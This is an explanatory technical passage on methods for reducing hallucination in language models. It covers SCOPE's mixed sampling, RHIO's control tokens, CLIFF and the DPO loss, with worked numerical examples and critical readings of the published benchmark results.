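Duong and colleagues insert stored knowledge into an output as the model writes it. Their method, SCOPE, first fine-tunes a pretrained model on half of the training data. It then uses the fine-tuned and pretrained versions together to write an unfaithful output for each example in the other half. The fine-tuned version receives the context. The pretrained version receives only the words written so far. For each token, the procedure tosses a weighted coin to decide which version writes it:

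$$\alpha_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\alpha), \qquad y_t^- \sim \begin{cases} p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-, c) & \text{if } \alpha_t = 0 \\ p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-) & \text{if } \alpha_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the fine-tuned version, $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the pretrained version, and the minus sign marks the unfaithful sample. The coin lands on the pretrained version with probability $\alpha$.

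With $\alpha = 0.5$, the table follows one sentence about the patient, treating each word as a token. The coin tosses and probabilities are invented. The output so far is "45 y.o. male with a".

| Step | Version that writes | Word drawn | Probability of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned | cough | 0.90 |
| 2 | Pretrained | and | 0.25 |
| 3 | Pretrained | fever | 0.40 |
| 4 | Fine-tuned | due | 0.70 |
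| 5 | Fine-tuned | to | 0.99 |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | pneumonia | 0.95 |
| 7 | Pretrained | is | 0.10 |
| 8 | Fine-tuned | given | 0.80 |
| 9 | Pretrained | amoxicillin | 0.30 |

The result is "45 y.o. male with a cough and fever due to pneumonia is given amoxicillin". It reads well but contains two unsupported details, "fever" and "amoxicillin", both added by the pretrained version. The fine-tuned version continues smoothly after "fever" because the word is now part of the text before it. The pretrained version can name a suitable drug at step 9 without access to the record because the output already contains "pneumonia".

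Mixing makes such errors more common but does not guarantee them. If the fine-tuned version gives "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.05 at step 9, the word's overall probability before the coin toss is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.175$. The pretrained version could also have drawn "antibiotics", and at step 7 it added only the harmless word "is". With a low $\alpha$, the pretrained version may write none of the output. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that the fine-tuned version writes all of a 20-token output is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

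Duong and colleagues show how the samples change with $\alpha$, using a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as governor number 76 of South Carolina, in office from December 1, 1874:

- At 0, the output correctly describes him as the 76th governor, in 1874.
- At 0.1, it adds that he was the first governor "elected by popular vote", which the table does not mention.
- At 0.2, he becomes the "19th and final" governor.
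- At 0.4, he becomes the first woman elected governor in the United States.
- At 0.5, he is the 7th governor and takes office in 1974.
- At 0.8, the output is about a Japanese astronomer's discovery.

In their main experiments, they chose values between 0.4 and 0.6. The outputs about Chamberlain at 0.4 and 0.5 contain gross errors, so samples evidently don't have to be subtle to be useful. The method needs no external tools or search for retrieval heads, but the coin flip determines where the pretrained version is used, so errors can appear where the model would rarely make them, such as in the middle of a name. At $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, Chamberlain's first names became "Daniel P."

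### Comparing the sources

Huang and colleagues repeated RHIO's training with unfaithful samples from other sources. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replace entities in the faithful answers or corrupt the relations between them. Training on either kind of edit improved faithfulness only marginally. Training on samples from masked heads improved it more than training on prompted samples did.

These samples also differed in which model wrote them. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the edited versions, while the model that Huang and colleagues were training wrote the masked samples. The masked samples' advantage over edits could partly come from this closer match to the model being trained, or from the difference in style between the good and bad answers. Style is less likely to explain their advantage over prompting, because Llama-2 models wrote the samples in both cases.

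A useful control would be to train on answers from the same model with random heads masked. These answers are also somewhat damaged, so they would show whether the choice of heads matters. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) includes this control in a study of models that answer questions about images. It masks 20 retrieval heads to produce the rejected answers, and trains a second model on answers produced with 20 random heads masked.

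Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from its own errors. They generated one set of samples with Llama-2-7B and another with Llama-2-13B, masking 100 attention heads in each model, and then trained each model separately on each set. Each model became more faithful when trained on its own samples than on the other model's. This is fairly good evidence for using the model's own errors, because if one set had been better overall, both models should have improved more with it. But masking 100 heads disables a larger share of the 7B model's heads than of the 13B model's, so the result may instead mean that the two models learn best from samples produced with different levels of damage. The models also belong to the same family, and samples from an unrelated model might differ more.

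The differences were small in Cao and Wang's comparison. They tested the five kinds of sample described above and a sixth, in which the summarizer rewrites everything from the first of two linked phrases onwards. They scored summaries with QuestEval, which compares answers drawn from the article with answers drawn from the summary. BART's score on BBC articles was 33.09 without unfaithful samples and between 33.15 and 33.35 with them, depending on the kind. The model's low-confidence summaries tied with refilled relations for the highest score. For PEGASUS on CNN/Daily Mail, they gave the smallest gain of the six.

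Human judges saw a clearer benefit on the BBC articles. When training used low-confidence samples as negatives, they found the summaries more factual than the ordinary model's in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. When the negative samples were summaries of other articles, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the two kinds of sample did about equally well, and judges found the summaries more factual in 20.0% and 20.7% of comparisons. Using realistic errors as negative samples therefore seems to help on some tasks and make little difference on others.

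Combining sources can cover more types of error. Adding entity swaps to the low-confidence summaries raised BART's QuestEval score on CNN/Daily Mail from 51.05 to 51.32, though two of the combinations on BBC articles did not improve on the best single source. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Duong and colleagues compared head masking with token mixing, so the choice depends mainly on what each requires. Masking requires access to the attention weights and a search for retrieval heads, while mixing requires a pretrained version of the same model.

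### Easy and hard samples

In his doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) tested how difficult the samples should be. He made 60 corrupted versions of each reference summary by swapping entities and refilling masked phrases, and used the reference and five paraphrases as good examples. He then chose two good and two bad summaries for training, based on how likely the model was to write them.

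He measured this by the average log-probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c).$$

A hard set contains the bad summaries the model is most likely to write and the good ones it is least likely to write. An easy set is the reverse. The table shows the gain from this training, in standard deviations, on a score that combines three automatic measures of faithfulness.

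| Selection | Hospital notes | Chemistry papers | Biomedical papers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Hard sets did best on average, but most of their advantage came from the chemistry papers. On hospital notes, easy sets did just as well, and on biomedical papers, random selection did slightly better. The result for hospital notes is difficult to interpret because the reference summaries and all the corrupted versions had the same average score, 0.52, on one of the three measures. Hard sets also differ from easy ones in their good summaries, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bad summaries.

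Experts confirmed the improvement on chemistry papers, finding an average of 1.90 errors per abstract after training on hard sets, compared with 3.24 before. They also ranked the abstracts written after training slightly lower for how well they covered the papers' main points.

Plausible errors also worked better in a more recent experiment in mathematics. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a model on correct solutions with wrong ones added. Adding nearly correct solutions raised average accuracy by 2.02 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.92 points. Adding clearly invalid solutions lowered these figures by 0.52 and 4.03 points. The result shows that bad samples can harm a model as well as waste training time, although errors in mathematics are not the same as unsupported statements.

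### Checking the samples

The ideal sample is an unfaithful output that the model is likely to write, but the outputs a model is most likely to write are often faithful. Selecting only by probability would mislabel many faithful outputs as unfaithful. It is safer to check support first, then rank the unsupported outputs by difficulty.

A support checker's flags are more reliable here than on the model's ordinary outputs, because unfaithful samples are common. Suppose 80% of the masked or mixed outputs are unfaithful, and the checker has the same accuracy as in the earlier example. Out of 1,000 samples, it flags 720 unfaithful ones and 10 faithful ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct. But the 80 unfaithful samples it misses are likely to be subtle additions such as "amoxicillin", which are especially useful for training. If the samples were made by editing, one can recover some of the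 missed ones by asking whether the context supports the changed words specifically.

If a sample meant to be unfaithful is faithful by chance, preference training lowers the probability of an answer that the context supports. If the sample is also almost identical to the preferred answer, the model is trained to favor one of two texts that differ only in unimportant wording. In SCOPE, training on samples with too little noise made both the preferred and rejected answers less probable and led the model to repeat itself.

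Broken text is mostly wasted in preference training, because the model can easily tell it from the good answer. SCOPE gained almost nothing over ordinary fine-tuning when the noise was too high. Control-token training teaches the model to write the unfaithful samples when it receives the [NEG] token, so if those samples are broken, it learns to write broken text.

A support checker cannot reliably find broken text. Duong and colleagues found that AlignScore fell as they added noise to summaries of BBC articles, then rose slightly and levelled off above zero, even though the samples had become irrelevant. The average log-probability used by Adams is a better starting point. Samples with very low values under the normal model are likely to be garbled or off topic, but some may only contain a surprising error, so it is worth reading a few before setting a cutoff.

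One can test for shortcuts by training a small classifier to distinguish good samples from bad ones without giving it the context. It may legitimately recognize some bad samples because they are implausible on their own, such as a statement that a dead owl is recovering. But if it is almost always right, the bad samples probably differ from the good ones in length, style or fluency, and the model could learn those differences too.

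It also helps to read about 100 samples from each method or setting before generating the full set. Duong and colleagues sort errors into contradictions of the data, statements the data cannot confirm, and irrelevant statements. Adding categories for faithful and broken outputs would show whether to change $N$ or $\alpha$. With 100 samples, the estimated share in any category is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice if a third of the "unfaithful" answers are faithful.

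## Training with control tokens

A developer can use unfaithful samples in ordinary supervised fine-tuning by labeling each training example with a special token, called a control token. The developer puts [POS] before examples with faithful answers and [NEG] before examples with unfaithful ones, then fine-tunes the model on both. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies [POS].

In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 training answers name amoxicillin without support, so a model trained on them without labels names the drug 60% of the time. Suppose the labels come from the good checker in the first section, which accepts 95% of faithful answers and rejects 90% of unfaithful ones. The checker gives [POS] to 38 of the 40 faithful answers and, by mistake, to 6 of the 60 unfaithful ones. A model trained with these labels names amoxicillin 14% of the time after [POS] (6 of 44 answers)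 and 96% of the time after [NEG] (54 of 56).

Deleting the 56 [NEG] answers and training on the other 44 would give the same 14%. Control tokens are therefore worth the extra work only if the model learns something useful from the [NEG] answers.

### Labels for noisy data, 2020 to 2023

Early work applied labels to datasets that already contained many unsupported statements. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) used WikiBio, where most of the Wikipedia sentences include information missing from their tables. The method scores each sentence with two language models, one with access to the table and one without. For example, a table might list someone's profession as writer but give no nationality, while the sentence calls the person "a french writer". After "a", the model with the table assigns high probability to "writer", while the model without it leaves some probability for nationalities.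 "French" is then more probable under the model without the table, which suggests that the table does not support it.

The score is the share of tokens for which this happens and the model with the table also predicted a different token:

$$\text{noise}(c,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t\neq y_t \ \text{ and }\ p_{\text{blind}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})>p_{\text{table}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},c)\big]$$

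Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the most probable token under the model with the table, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Filippova sorted the sentences by score into five groups of equal size, gave each group its own control token, and used the cleanest group's token to generate new sentences. Human raters judged 66% of these faithful, compared with 51% from the same model trained without control tokens. Sentences from both models expressed an average of 4.5 table cells.

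The two-model score can fail to penalize unsupported details that are easy to guess. For example, a sentence that calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager gets a perfect score of zero. His table lists neither an occupation nor a nationality, but the names of his clubs make both easy to infer. The score would probably also fail to penalize an unsupported mention of "amoxicillin" for a patient with pneumonia.

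In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) trained dialogue models on conversations in which one person draws on Wikipedia passages. People add opinions and personal stories when they chat, and the passage supported only 23% of the training responses, according to an entailment classifier. The researchers labelled each response with three tokens. One recorded the classifier's result, one showed whether the response's word overlap with the passage was high, medium or low, and one showed whether it used words such as "I". With the tokens set for faithful text, human ratings of the faithfulness of Google's pretrained T5 model rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, while ratings of its relevance fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66. Some replies recited the passage instead of answering. For example, when a user said they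 had no sense of balance, a GPT-2 model with the tokens replied that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials".

In *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) used three tokens, for low, medium and high levels of hallucination. One of their datasets pairs facts about houses with estate agents' advertisements. On this dataset, the tokens alone raised FactCC, an automatic faithfulness score, from 49.5 to 53.0, while a contrastive loss without tokens raised it to 63.0. The gain from the tokens was probably small partly because they only rank the advertisements against each other. If even the best third contain many unsupported claims, asking for similar text cannot help much.

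### RHIO's training loss

Each of RHIO's 5,677 training questions has a faithful answer $y^+$ from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and an unfaithful answer $y^-$ from the model with masked heads. For one question $x$ with documents $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^+ \mid \text{[POS]}, x, c)\; -\; \log p(y^- \mid \text{[NEG]}, x, c).$$

Each term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for one answer. Neither term directly penalises the unfaithful answer after [POS], which is the main difference from preference training.

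The two answers about the patient differ in one word, which is "antibiotics" after [POS] and "amoxicillin" after [NEG]. A model that ignores the tokens has to predict the same probabilities in both cases, so its total loss on this word is lowest when it gives each word a probability of 50%, which gives $-\log 0.5 - \log 0.5 = 1.39$. If the model instead gives the right word a probability of 95% after each token, the loss falls to 0.10. Training therefore rewards the model for detecting whatever separates the two kinds of answer.

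The paper is inconsistent about where the token goes. In the loss, it comes before the question and documents, but in the decoding formula it comes directly before the answer. Attention heads can draw only on earlier positions, so the token can change how the model processes the documents only if it comes before them; otherwise it can affect only how the model writes the answer. Huang and colleagues do not compare the two positions. The token should be in the same position in training and in use.

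### Results on GroundBench

To test RHIO, Huang and colleagues assembled GroundBench from five existing datasets of questions with paragraph-length answers. CLAPNQ and QuoteSum consist largely of search queries, ExpertQA has questions from specialists in 32 fields, HAGRID has information-seeking questions about Wikipedia, and ELI5-WebGPT comes from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The researchers chose the documents and questions so that the documents always contain enough information for an answer. This makes unsupported statements easier to attribute to the model, but GroundBench therefore cannot test whether a model declines to answer when the documents are insufficient.

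The table gives the average support per sentence for Llama-2-7B, as scored by MiniCheck. The comparison model was trained on the same faithful answers but no unfaithful ones. The last column shows results with an added decoding step that subtracts the model's [NEG] predictions from its [POS] predictions.

| Dataset | Questions | Faithful answers only | Control tokens | Tokens and decoding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
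| CLAPNQ | 300 | 82.46 | 88.57 | 90.34 |
| ExpertQA | 527 | 68.14 | 73.37 | 75.49 |
| HAGRID | 496 | 78.14 | 84.54 | 86.43 |
| ELI5-WebGPT | 271 | 73.25 | 79.00 | 82.51 |
| QuoteSum | 1,319 | 62.93 | 74.68 | 76.98 |
| Average | | 72.98 | 80.03 | 82.35 |

The paper's headline gain of 12.84% is relative. The average rose by 9.37 points, and the tokens account for about three quarters of that. Results for Llama-2-13B were similar, at 74.40, 80.42 and 83.77. The training questions come from Natural Questions, which also supplied queries for CLAPNQ and QuoteSum, but faithfulness improved on the other three datasets too.

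Huang and colleagues also report that RHIO outperforms GPT-4o. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.33 with only a prompt. The 7B RHIO model scored 0.02 points higher, and the 13B model 1.44 points higher. Matching a much larger model on this measure was a good result for a small model from 2023, but it doesn't show how RHIO would compare with current models.

### Faithfulness and coverage

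Some of the gain may come from answers that contain less information. On ELI5-WebGPT, Huang and colleagues split a human answer into claims and measured how many of them the model's answer supported. This claim recall fell from 47.85 for the 7B comparison model to 43.05 with control tokens and 42.07 with the decoding step. For the 13B model, recall rose slightly with control tokens, from 47.72 to 48.13, but fell to 42.84 when they added the decoding step.

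Recall can fall without any loss of supported content, because a model that stops adding stored knowledge also drops some claims that happen to match the human answer. A faithfulness average cannot distinguish this from a fall caused by leaving out supported content. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows how much such an average can miss, using data on Formula One races for which the researchers could list every relevant fact. The frontier model with the highest share of supported claims mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts, and the ranking of models changed when the researchers also counted coverage.

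Two human annotators did not find RHIO's answers less complete. They read 200 answers from four systems, judged whether the documents supported each statement, and rated completeness from 1 to 5.

| System | Completeness | Fully supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, faithful answers only | 3.2 | 76.8% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2-13B with RHIO | 3.8 | 87.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
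| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3.7 | 82.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 86.5% | 8.1% | 5.4% |

RHIO improved both qualities over the comparison model, although its claim recall on ELI5-WebGPT was lower. Claim recall covers only that dataset and uses a human answer as its standard, while the annotators checked answers from all five datasets for relevant information from the documents. With about 50 answers per system, RHIO's one-point lead over GPT-4o in fully supported statements could easily be chance. GPT-4o's answers were also more complete.

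### Why unfaithful examples might help

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the [NEG] answers would make no difference to what the model writes after [POS]. The first term of the loss would determine that on its own, and the model would be exactly as faithful as its [POS] training answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote those answers, and it scored only 75.87 on GroundBench. The 7B model scored 80.03 after training with tokens, so it seems to have learned something that the faithful answers alone did not teach. (It also covered fewer claims on ELI5-WebGPT than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had a recall of 51.66, so saying less may be part of the explanation.)

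The benefit probably comes from using the same weights for both kinds of answer. The model can often predict a faithful answer partly from stored knowledge, as in the earlier example of Einstein and the violin, so training on that answer need not make it rely more on the documents. The masked model's answer to the same question differs mainly in how much it uses the documents. To predict both answers well, the model has to adjust its use of the context according to the token. It may learn a switch between context and stored knowledge like the one Minder and colleagues found, and [POS] would then set this switch towards the context on new questions too. One could test this by checking whether changing [NEG] to [POS] moves the residual stream along the direction they identified.

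Extra training is unlikely to account for most of RHIO's gain in faithfulness. RHIO's model had twice as many training examples as the comparison model, so with three passes over the data and batches of 64, its weights were updated about 532 times instead of 266. But when Huang and colleagues used edited answers as the [NEG] examples, faithfulness barely improved, although training presumably involved just as many updates.

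The difference in style between the two kinds of answer is harder to rule out as an explanation. The comparison model also learned the style of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so imitating that style cannot explain why the two models differ. But contrast with Llama-2's answers could push the model further from Llama-2's behavior in general, including its tendency to add stored knowledge.

### Testing for leakage between the labels

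The model could learn unsupported details from the [NEG] answers and also write them after [POS]. RHIO's higher average shows that the benefit outweighed any such effect, but some errors may still have become more common. Huang and colleagues do not report how the model behaves after [NEG] or without a token, so their results give little indication of how well the labels separate the two kinds of answer.

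A developer can test directly whether content from [NEG] answers leaks into [POS] outputs by planting a harmless marker, such as the name of an invented hospital, in some of the [NEG] training answers and in no others. If the trained model mentions the hospital after [POS], the marker has leaked. Even a few mentions would be informative, because the same model trained without the marker should never mention the hospital.

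Ordinary errors may spread more easily than planted details, which are unusual. To test for ordinary errors, one can take unfaithful answers that the model has not trained on and measure how much training changes their probability after [POS]. Leakage is more likely if they gain probability relative to faithful answers to the same questions. A rise alone does not prove leakage, because any training on similar questions makes fluent answers more probable. One can also vary the number of [NEG] examples while keeping the [POS] examples and the number of updates fixed. If faithfulness after [POS] rises at first and then falls, the [NEG] examples added beyond the peak harm faithfulness more than they help it.

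Testing the model without any token is also worthwhile. Half of RHIO's training answers were unfaithful, and the loss does not specify what the model should write when the token is missing. An application that omits [POS] could therefore get worse answers than it would from a model trained without the [NEG] examples.

Even when the labels stay separate, a token can come to stand for more than the developer intended. In Rashkin and colleagues' experiments, the token for avoiding the first person alone raised the share of T5's responses supported by the passage from 44% to 65%. This side effect was useful, but others are not. When Filippova scored WikiBio sentences by word overlap with the table instead of with the two models, the token for clean text produced more faithful sentences (76%), but they were slightly shorter and covered fewer table cells (4.3 on average). The model may have partly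 learned to treat the token as a signal for short sentences, because these have less room for unsupported words.

### A token for questions that depend on the context

A control token can also mark examples that depend on the context, without labelling any answer as bad. Wang, Bai and colleagues tried this in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, after finding that the markers chat models normally receive to separate the user's text from the assistant's already act somewhat like an accidental control token. In a needle test, Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with these markers and 95.8% without them. In every model they examined, an attention head that reads from the context also gave less attention to the user's text when the markers were present.

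To find the context-dependent instructions, whose scarcity they suspect as the cause, they measured how much attention each training answer $Y$ gives to the user's text $U$:

$$s(Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\,\max_{h}\sum_{x\in U}A_h(y,x)$$

Here $A_h(y,x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to user token $x$ when it processes answer token $y$. At each answer token, the score uses the head that gives the most attention to the user's text, and it averages these values over the answer. The researchers computed it in one middle layer of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and added a token called [IND] to every instruction whose answer scored above 0.6. In the ShareGPT dataset, 10% of instructions had answers above this threshold, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. At a threshold of 0.5, the shares range from 14% to 34%.

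The researchers fine-tuned three models on each dataset, with and without the token. On SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a supplied passage, [IND] raised the scores of all nine models by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Some gains on the needle test were much larger. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT went from 34% to 70%, although the same model trained on UltraChat fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. These tests measure whether a response contains the right answer, not whether it also contains unsupported statements.

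The effect on general conversation was mixed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses out of 10, six of the nine models scored higher with [IND] and three scored lower. The largest drop was from 6.49 to 5.74. The researchers added the token to every test question, including those that do not depend on a supplied text. A user could leave it out of such questions, but the researchers did not test this. They also warn that models may learn to associate [IND] with other features of the marked examples, especially if these examples are few and unlike the rest. Consistent with this, TinyLlama's MT-Bench score fell from 4.08 to 3.68 as they raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, which reduced the number of marked examples.

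### Control tokens or filtering

Filtering is simpler than training with tokens, but whether it works as well seems to depend on how much the model can already do. Filippova trained a small model from scratch on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio, as ranked by word overlap. It did worse than a model trained on all the data with tokens based on the same ranking. On PARENT, which compares an output with both the table and a reference sentence, the filtered model scored 76.3 for precision and 37.7 for recall, while the model trained with tokens scored 79.5 and 40.9. A model that starts with no knowledge of English can learn a lot even from sentences with an unsupported detail. A filter that kept more of the data might have done better, though.

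Rashkin and colleagues got a different result with T5, a pretrained model. About 12,000 of their 73,571 training responses passed all three checks. The entailment classifier accepted 91.9% of the responses from T5 trained only on these, compared with 89.0% from T5 trained on all the data with control tokens. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the model with control tokens may be up to 2% better than the one trained on filtered data, but this matches only the version that scored 94.0%, which also resampled up to ten times until a response passed the checks. The filtered model did not resample. About 12,000 clean examples were apparently enough because T5 could already write fluently.

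In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on other kinds of unwanted text. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using one token for good text and another for bad. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with tokens. No other method, including filtering, scored lower on toxicity or leaks of personal information, but filtering was better at making models follow a Python style guide. For the tokens, they labelled each sentence or line separately, which worked much better than one label per document. Their filter removed whole documents, so the advantage of tokens may come partly from the finer labels.

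RHIO gives each answer only one label, even though the documents support parts of many [NEG] answers. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead trains a model to classify every token as correct or corrupted. If an edit changes "November" to "October", "October" is labeled as corrupted. This method needs samples with known error positions, so it can use edited answers but not answers from masked heads, whose error positions are unknown.

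A developer who already has a pretrained model and several thousand faithful answers should probably start by training on the answers alone. RHIO's comparison model was trained this way, on exactly the data that remains when the [NEG] answers are removed. The seven points that control tokens added over that model are the best evidence that unfaithful examples can help a pretrained model, provided they resemble the model's own errors.

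## Training the model to rank faithful outputs above unfaithful ones

With control tokens, a model learns to write both faithful and unfaithful answers, and the developer uses a token to request the faithful kind. Developers can also use the same pairs of answers to train the model on the difference between them. CLIFF, an early method of this kind, compares the model's internal representations of faithful and unfaithful outputs. Most work since 2023 instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to those outputs, usually with DPO.

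### CLIFF and the distance between summaries

Cao and Wang made their edited and low-confidence summaries for CLIFF, which trains a summarizer on several versions of each article's summary at once. The good versions are the dataset's own summary and a paraphrase, which they produced by machine-translating that summary into German and back. CLIFF turns each version into one vector $h$. It averages the model's final-layer outputs over all the tokens and passes the average through a small extra network. The loss for one article is

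$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{|P|}{2}} \sum_{\substack{y_i, y_j \in P \\ i \neq j}} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{y_k \in P \cup N,\; k \neq i} \exp(\cos(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of good summaries, $N$ is the set of bad ones, $\cos$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant that Cao and Wang set to 1. Suppose the two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and the one bad summary has a similarity of 0.8 to the first good one. The term for the first good summary is $\log(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 0.64. If training pushes the bad summary's similarity down to 0.2, the term falls to 0.40.

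CLIFF adds this loss to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The new loss changes the vectors from which the model computes its probabilities. It does not include the probability of a bad summary, so it affects what the model writes indirectly. Unlikelihood training, a rival method, directly lowers the probability of every token in the bad summary, including those in supported phrases such as "45 y.o. male with a cough". When Cao and Wang gave both methods the same bad summaries, CLIFF had the higher QuestEval score in 23 of 28 comparisons.

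The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were small. The best version of CLIFF raised PEGASUS's score from 32.50 to 33.21 on BBC articles and from 50.21 to 51.17 on CNN/Daily Mail. Using summaries of unrelated articles as the bad examples gave 51.03 on CNN/Daily Mail, so most of the gain there did not depend on realistic errors. Human judges saw a clearer improvement in BART's factual accuracy on BBC articles, as described earlier. They found those summaries less informative than the ordinary model's in 13.0% of comparisons and more informative in 8.7%, although the CLIFF paper calls them more informative.

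Duong and colleagues later retested CLIFF on larger models. On BBC articles, it raised Llama-2-7B's AlignScore from 56.25 to 57.46 and left Llama-2-13B's almost unchanged (56.53 before, 56.52 after). On summaries of medical papers, it lowered both models' scores by one to two points. GPT-4 rated CLIFF more favorably, judging the CLIFF-trained 7B model's BBC summaries more faithful than the ordinary model's in 50.6% of comparisons and less faithful in 37.4%.

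Duong and colleagues suspect that CLIFF works less well on large models because Cao and Wang designed it for smaller ones with a different architecture. Another possible reason is that a 7-billion-parameter model can easily recognise the errors in the bad summaries used for the retest, which were only of the kind in which BART refills two linked phrases without seeing the article. Training with CLIFF's loss on SCOPE's samples would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include that experiment.

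### The DPO loss

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on the probabilities of whole outputs. It compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy from the start of training, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. For a faithful output $y^+$ and an unfaithful output $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big), \qquad \Delta^{\pm} = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm} \mid x, c)}.$$

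$\Delta^+$ is how much log-probability the good output has gained since training began, and $\Delta^-$ is the same for the bad one. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The table shows three cases with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Change in good output, $\Delta^+$ | Change in bad output, $\Delta^-$ | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
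| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +1 | −2 | 3 | 0.554 |
| −2 | −8 | 6 | 0.437 |

In the second row, the good output is 2.7 times as likely as before and the bad one about a seventh as likely, which is what a developer wants. The third row has a lower loss, but the good output is only a seventh as likely as before. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it keeps falling as long as the bad output loses probability faster than the good one.

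The lost probability must go to outputs outside the pair. Suppose the two outputs about the patient differ only in the word after "is given". The identical words before it cancel out of the loss, which then depends only on the probabilities of "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin". These start at 73% and 27%, as in the toy calculation. If training moves them to 95% and 5%, the loss is 0.600. If it moves them to 10% and 0.1%, the loss is lower, at 0.529, even though the model now writes some other word about 90% of the time. A developer should therefore track the log-probabilities of the good and bad outputs separately during training.

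The formula also determines how hard each pair pushes. If $m$ is the difference $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, the loss pushes the good output's log-probability up and the bad one's down with equal strength,

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta m)\big).$$

This push is strongest at the start and fades as the difference $m$ grows. It falls to about 1% of its initial strength by $m = 50$ when $\beta = 0.1$, and by $m = 5$ when $\beta = 1$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

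### SCOPE and the right amount of noise

In SCOPE, Duong and colleagues first fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the training data. They then apply DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to the other half, so that the model comes to prefer the dataset's own output to the mixed sample. The fine-tuned model from the first stage is the reference model for DPO.

Using half the data for the first stage lowers faithfulness only slightly. On BBC articles, Llama-2-7B scored 56.2 on AlignScore after fine-tuning on half of the examples and 56.4 after all of them. Uneven splits worked slightly less well than an even one on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. An entailment-based faithfulness score was 50.64 with an even split, 49.57 with a quarter of the data in the first stage, and 49.07 with three quarters.

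The noise level $\alpha$, the chance that the pretrained version writes a given token, matters far more. As mentioned earlier, too little noise made the model repeat itself and too much taught it almost nothing. Duong and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of both outputs during training, which helps to explain why:

- With low noise, both outputs lost probability, as in the third row of the table above. The mixed sample was so close to what the model would normally write that training could not lower its probability without lowering the good output's too.
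- With high noise, the mixed sample's probability collapsed almost at once. If the rejected text about a governor has turned into a description of a Japanese astronomer's discovery, $m$ grows quickly and the push soon fades.
- With $\alpha = 0.5$, the good output kept its probability and the mixed one lost probability more gradually, so the pairs remained useful for longer.

They therefore searched only between 0.4 and 0.6 and chose the value with the best faithfulness score on held-out examples. The table compares the resulting Llama-2 models with models trained by ordinary fine-tuning on all the data.

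| Texts and model size | AlignScore, fine-tuning | AlignScore, SCOPE | ROUGE-L, fine-tuning | ROUGE-L, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (XSum), 7B | 56.25 | 65.10 | 34.92 | 27.58 |
| BBC articles (XSum), 13B | 56.53 | 66.03 | 36.14 | 31.59 |
| Medical papers, 7B | 46.89 | 58.17 | 24.58 | 24.00 |
| Medical papers, 13B | 47.51 | 58.68 | 24.02 | 23.85 |
| Chat conversations, 7B | 80.66 | 83.67 | 45.20 | 42.15 |

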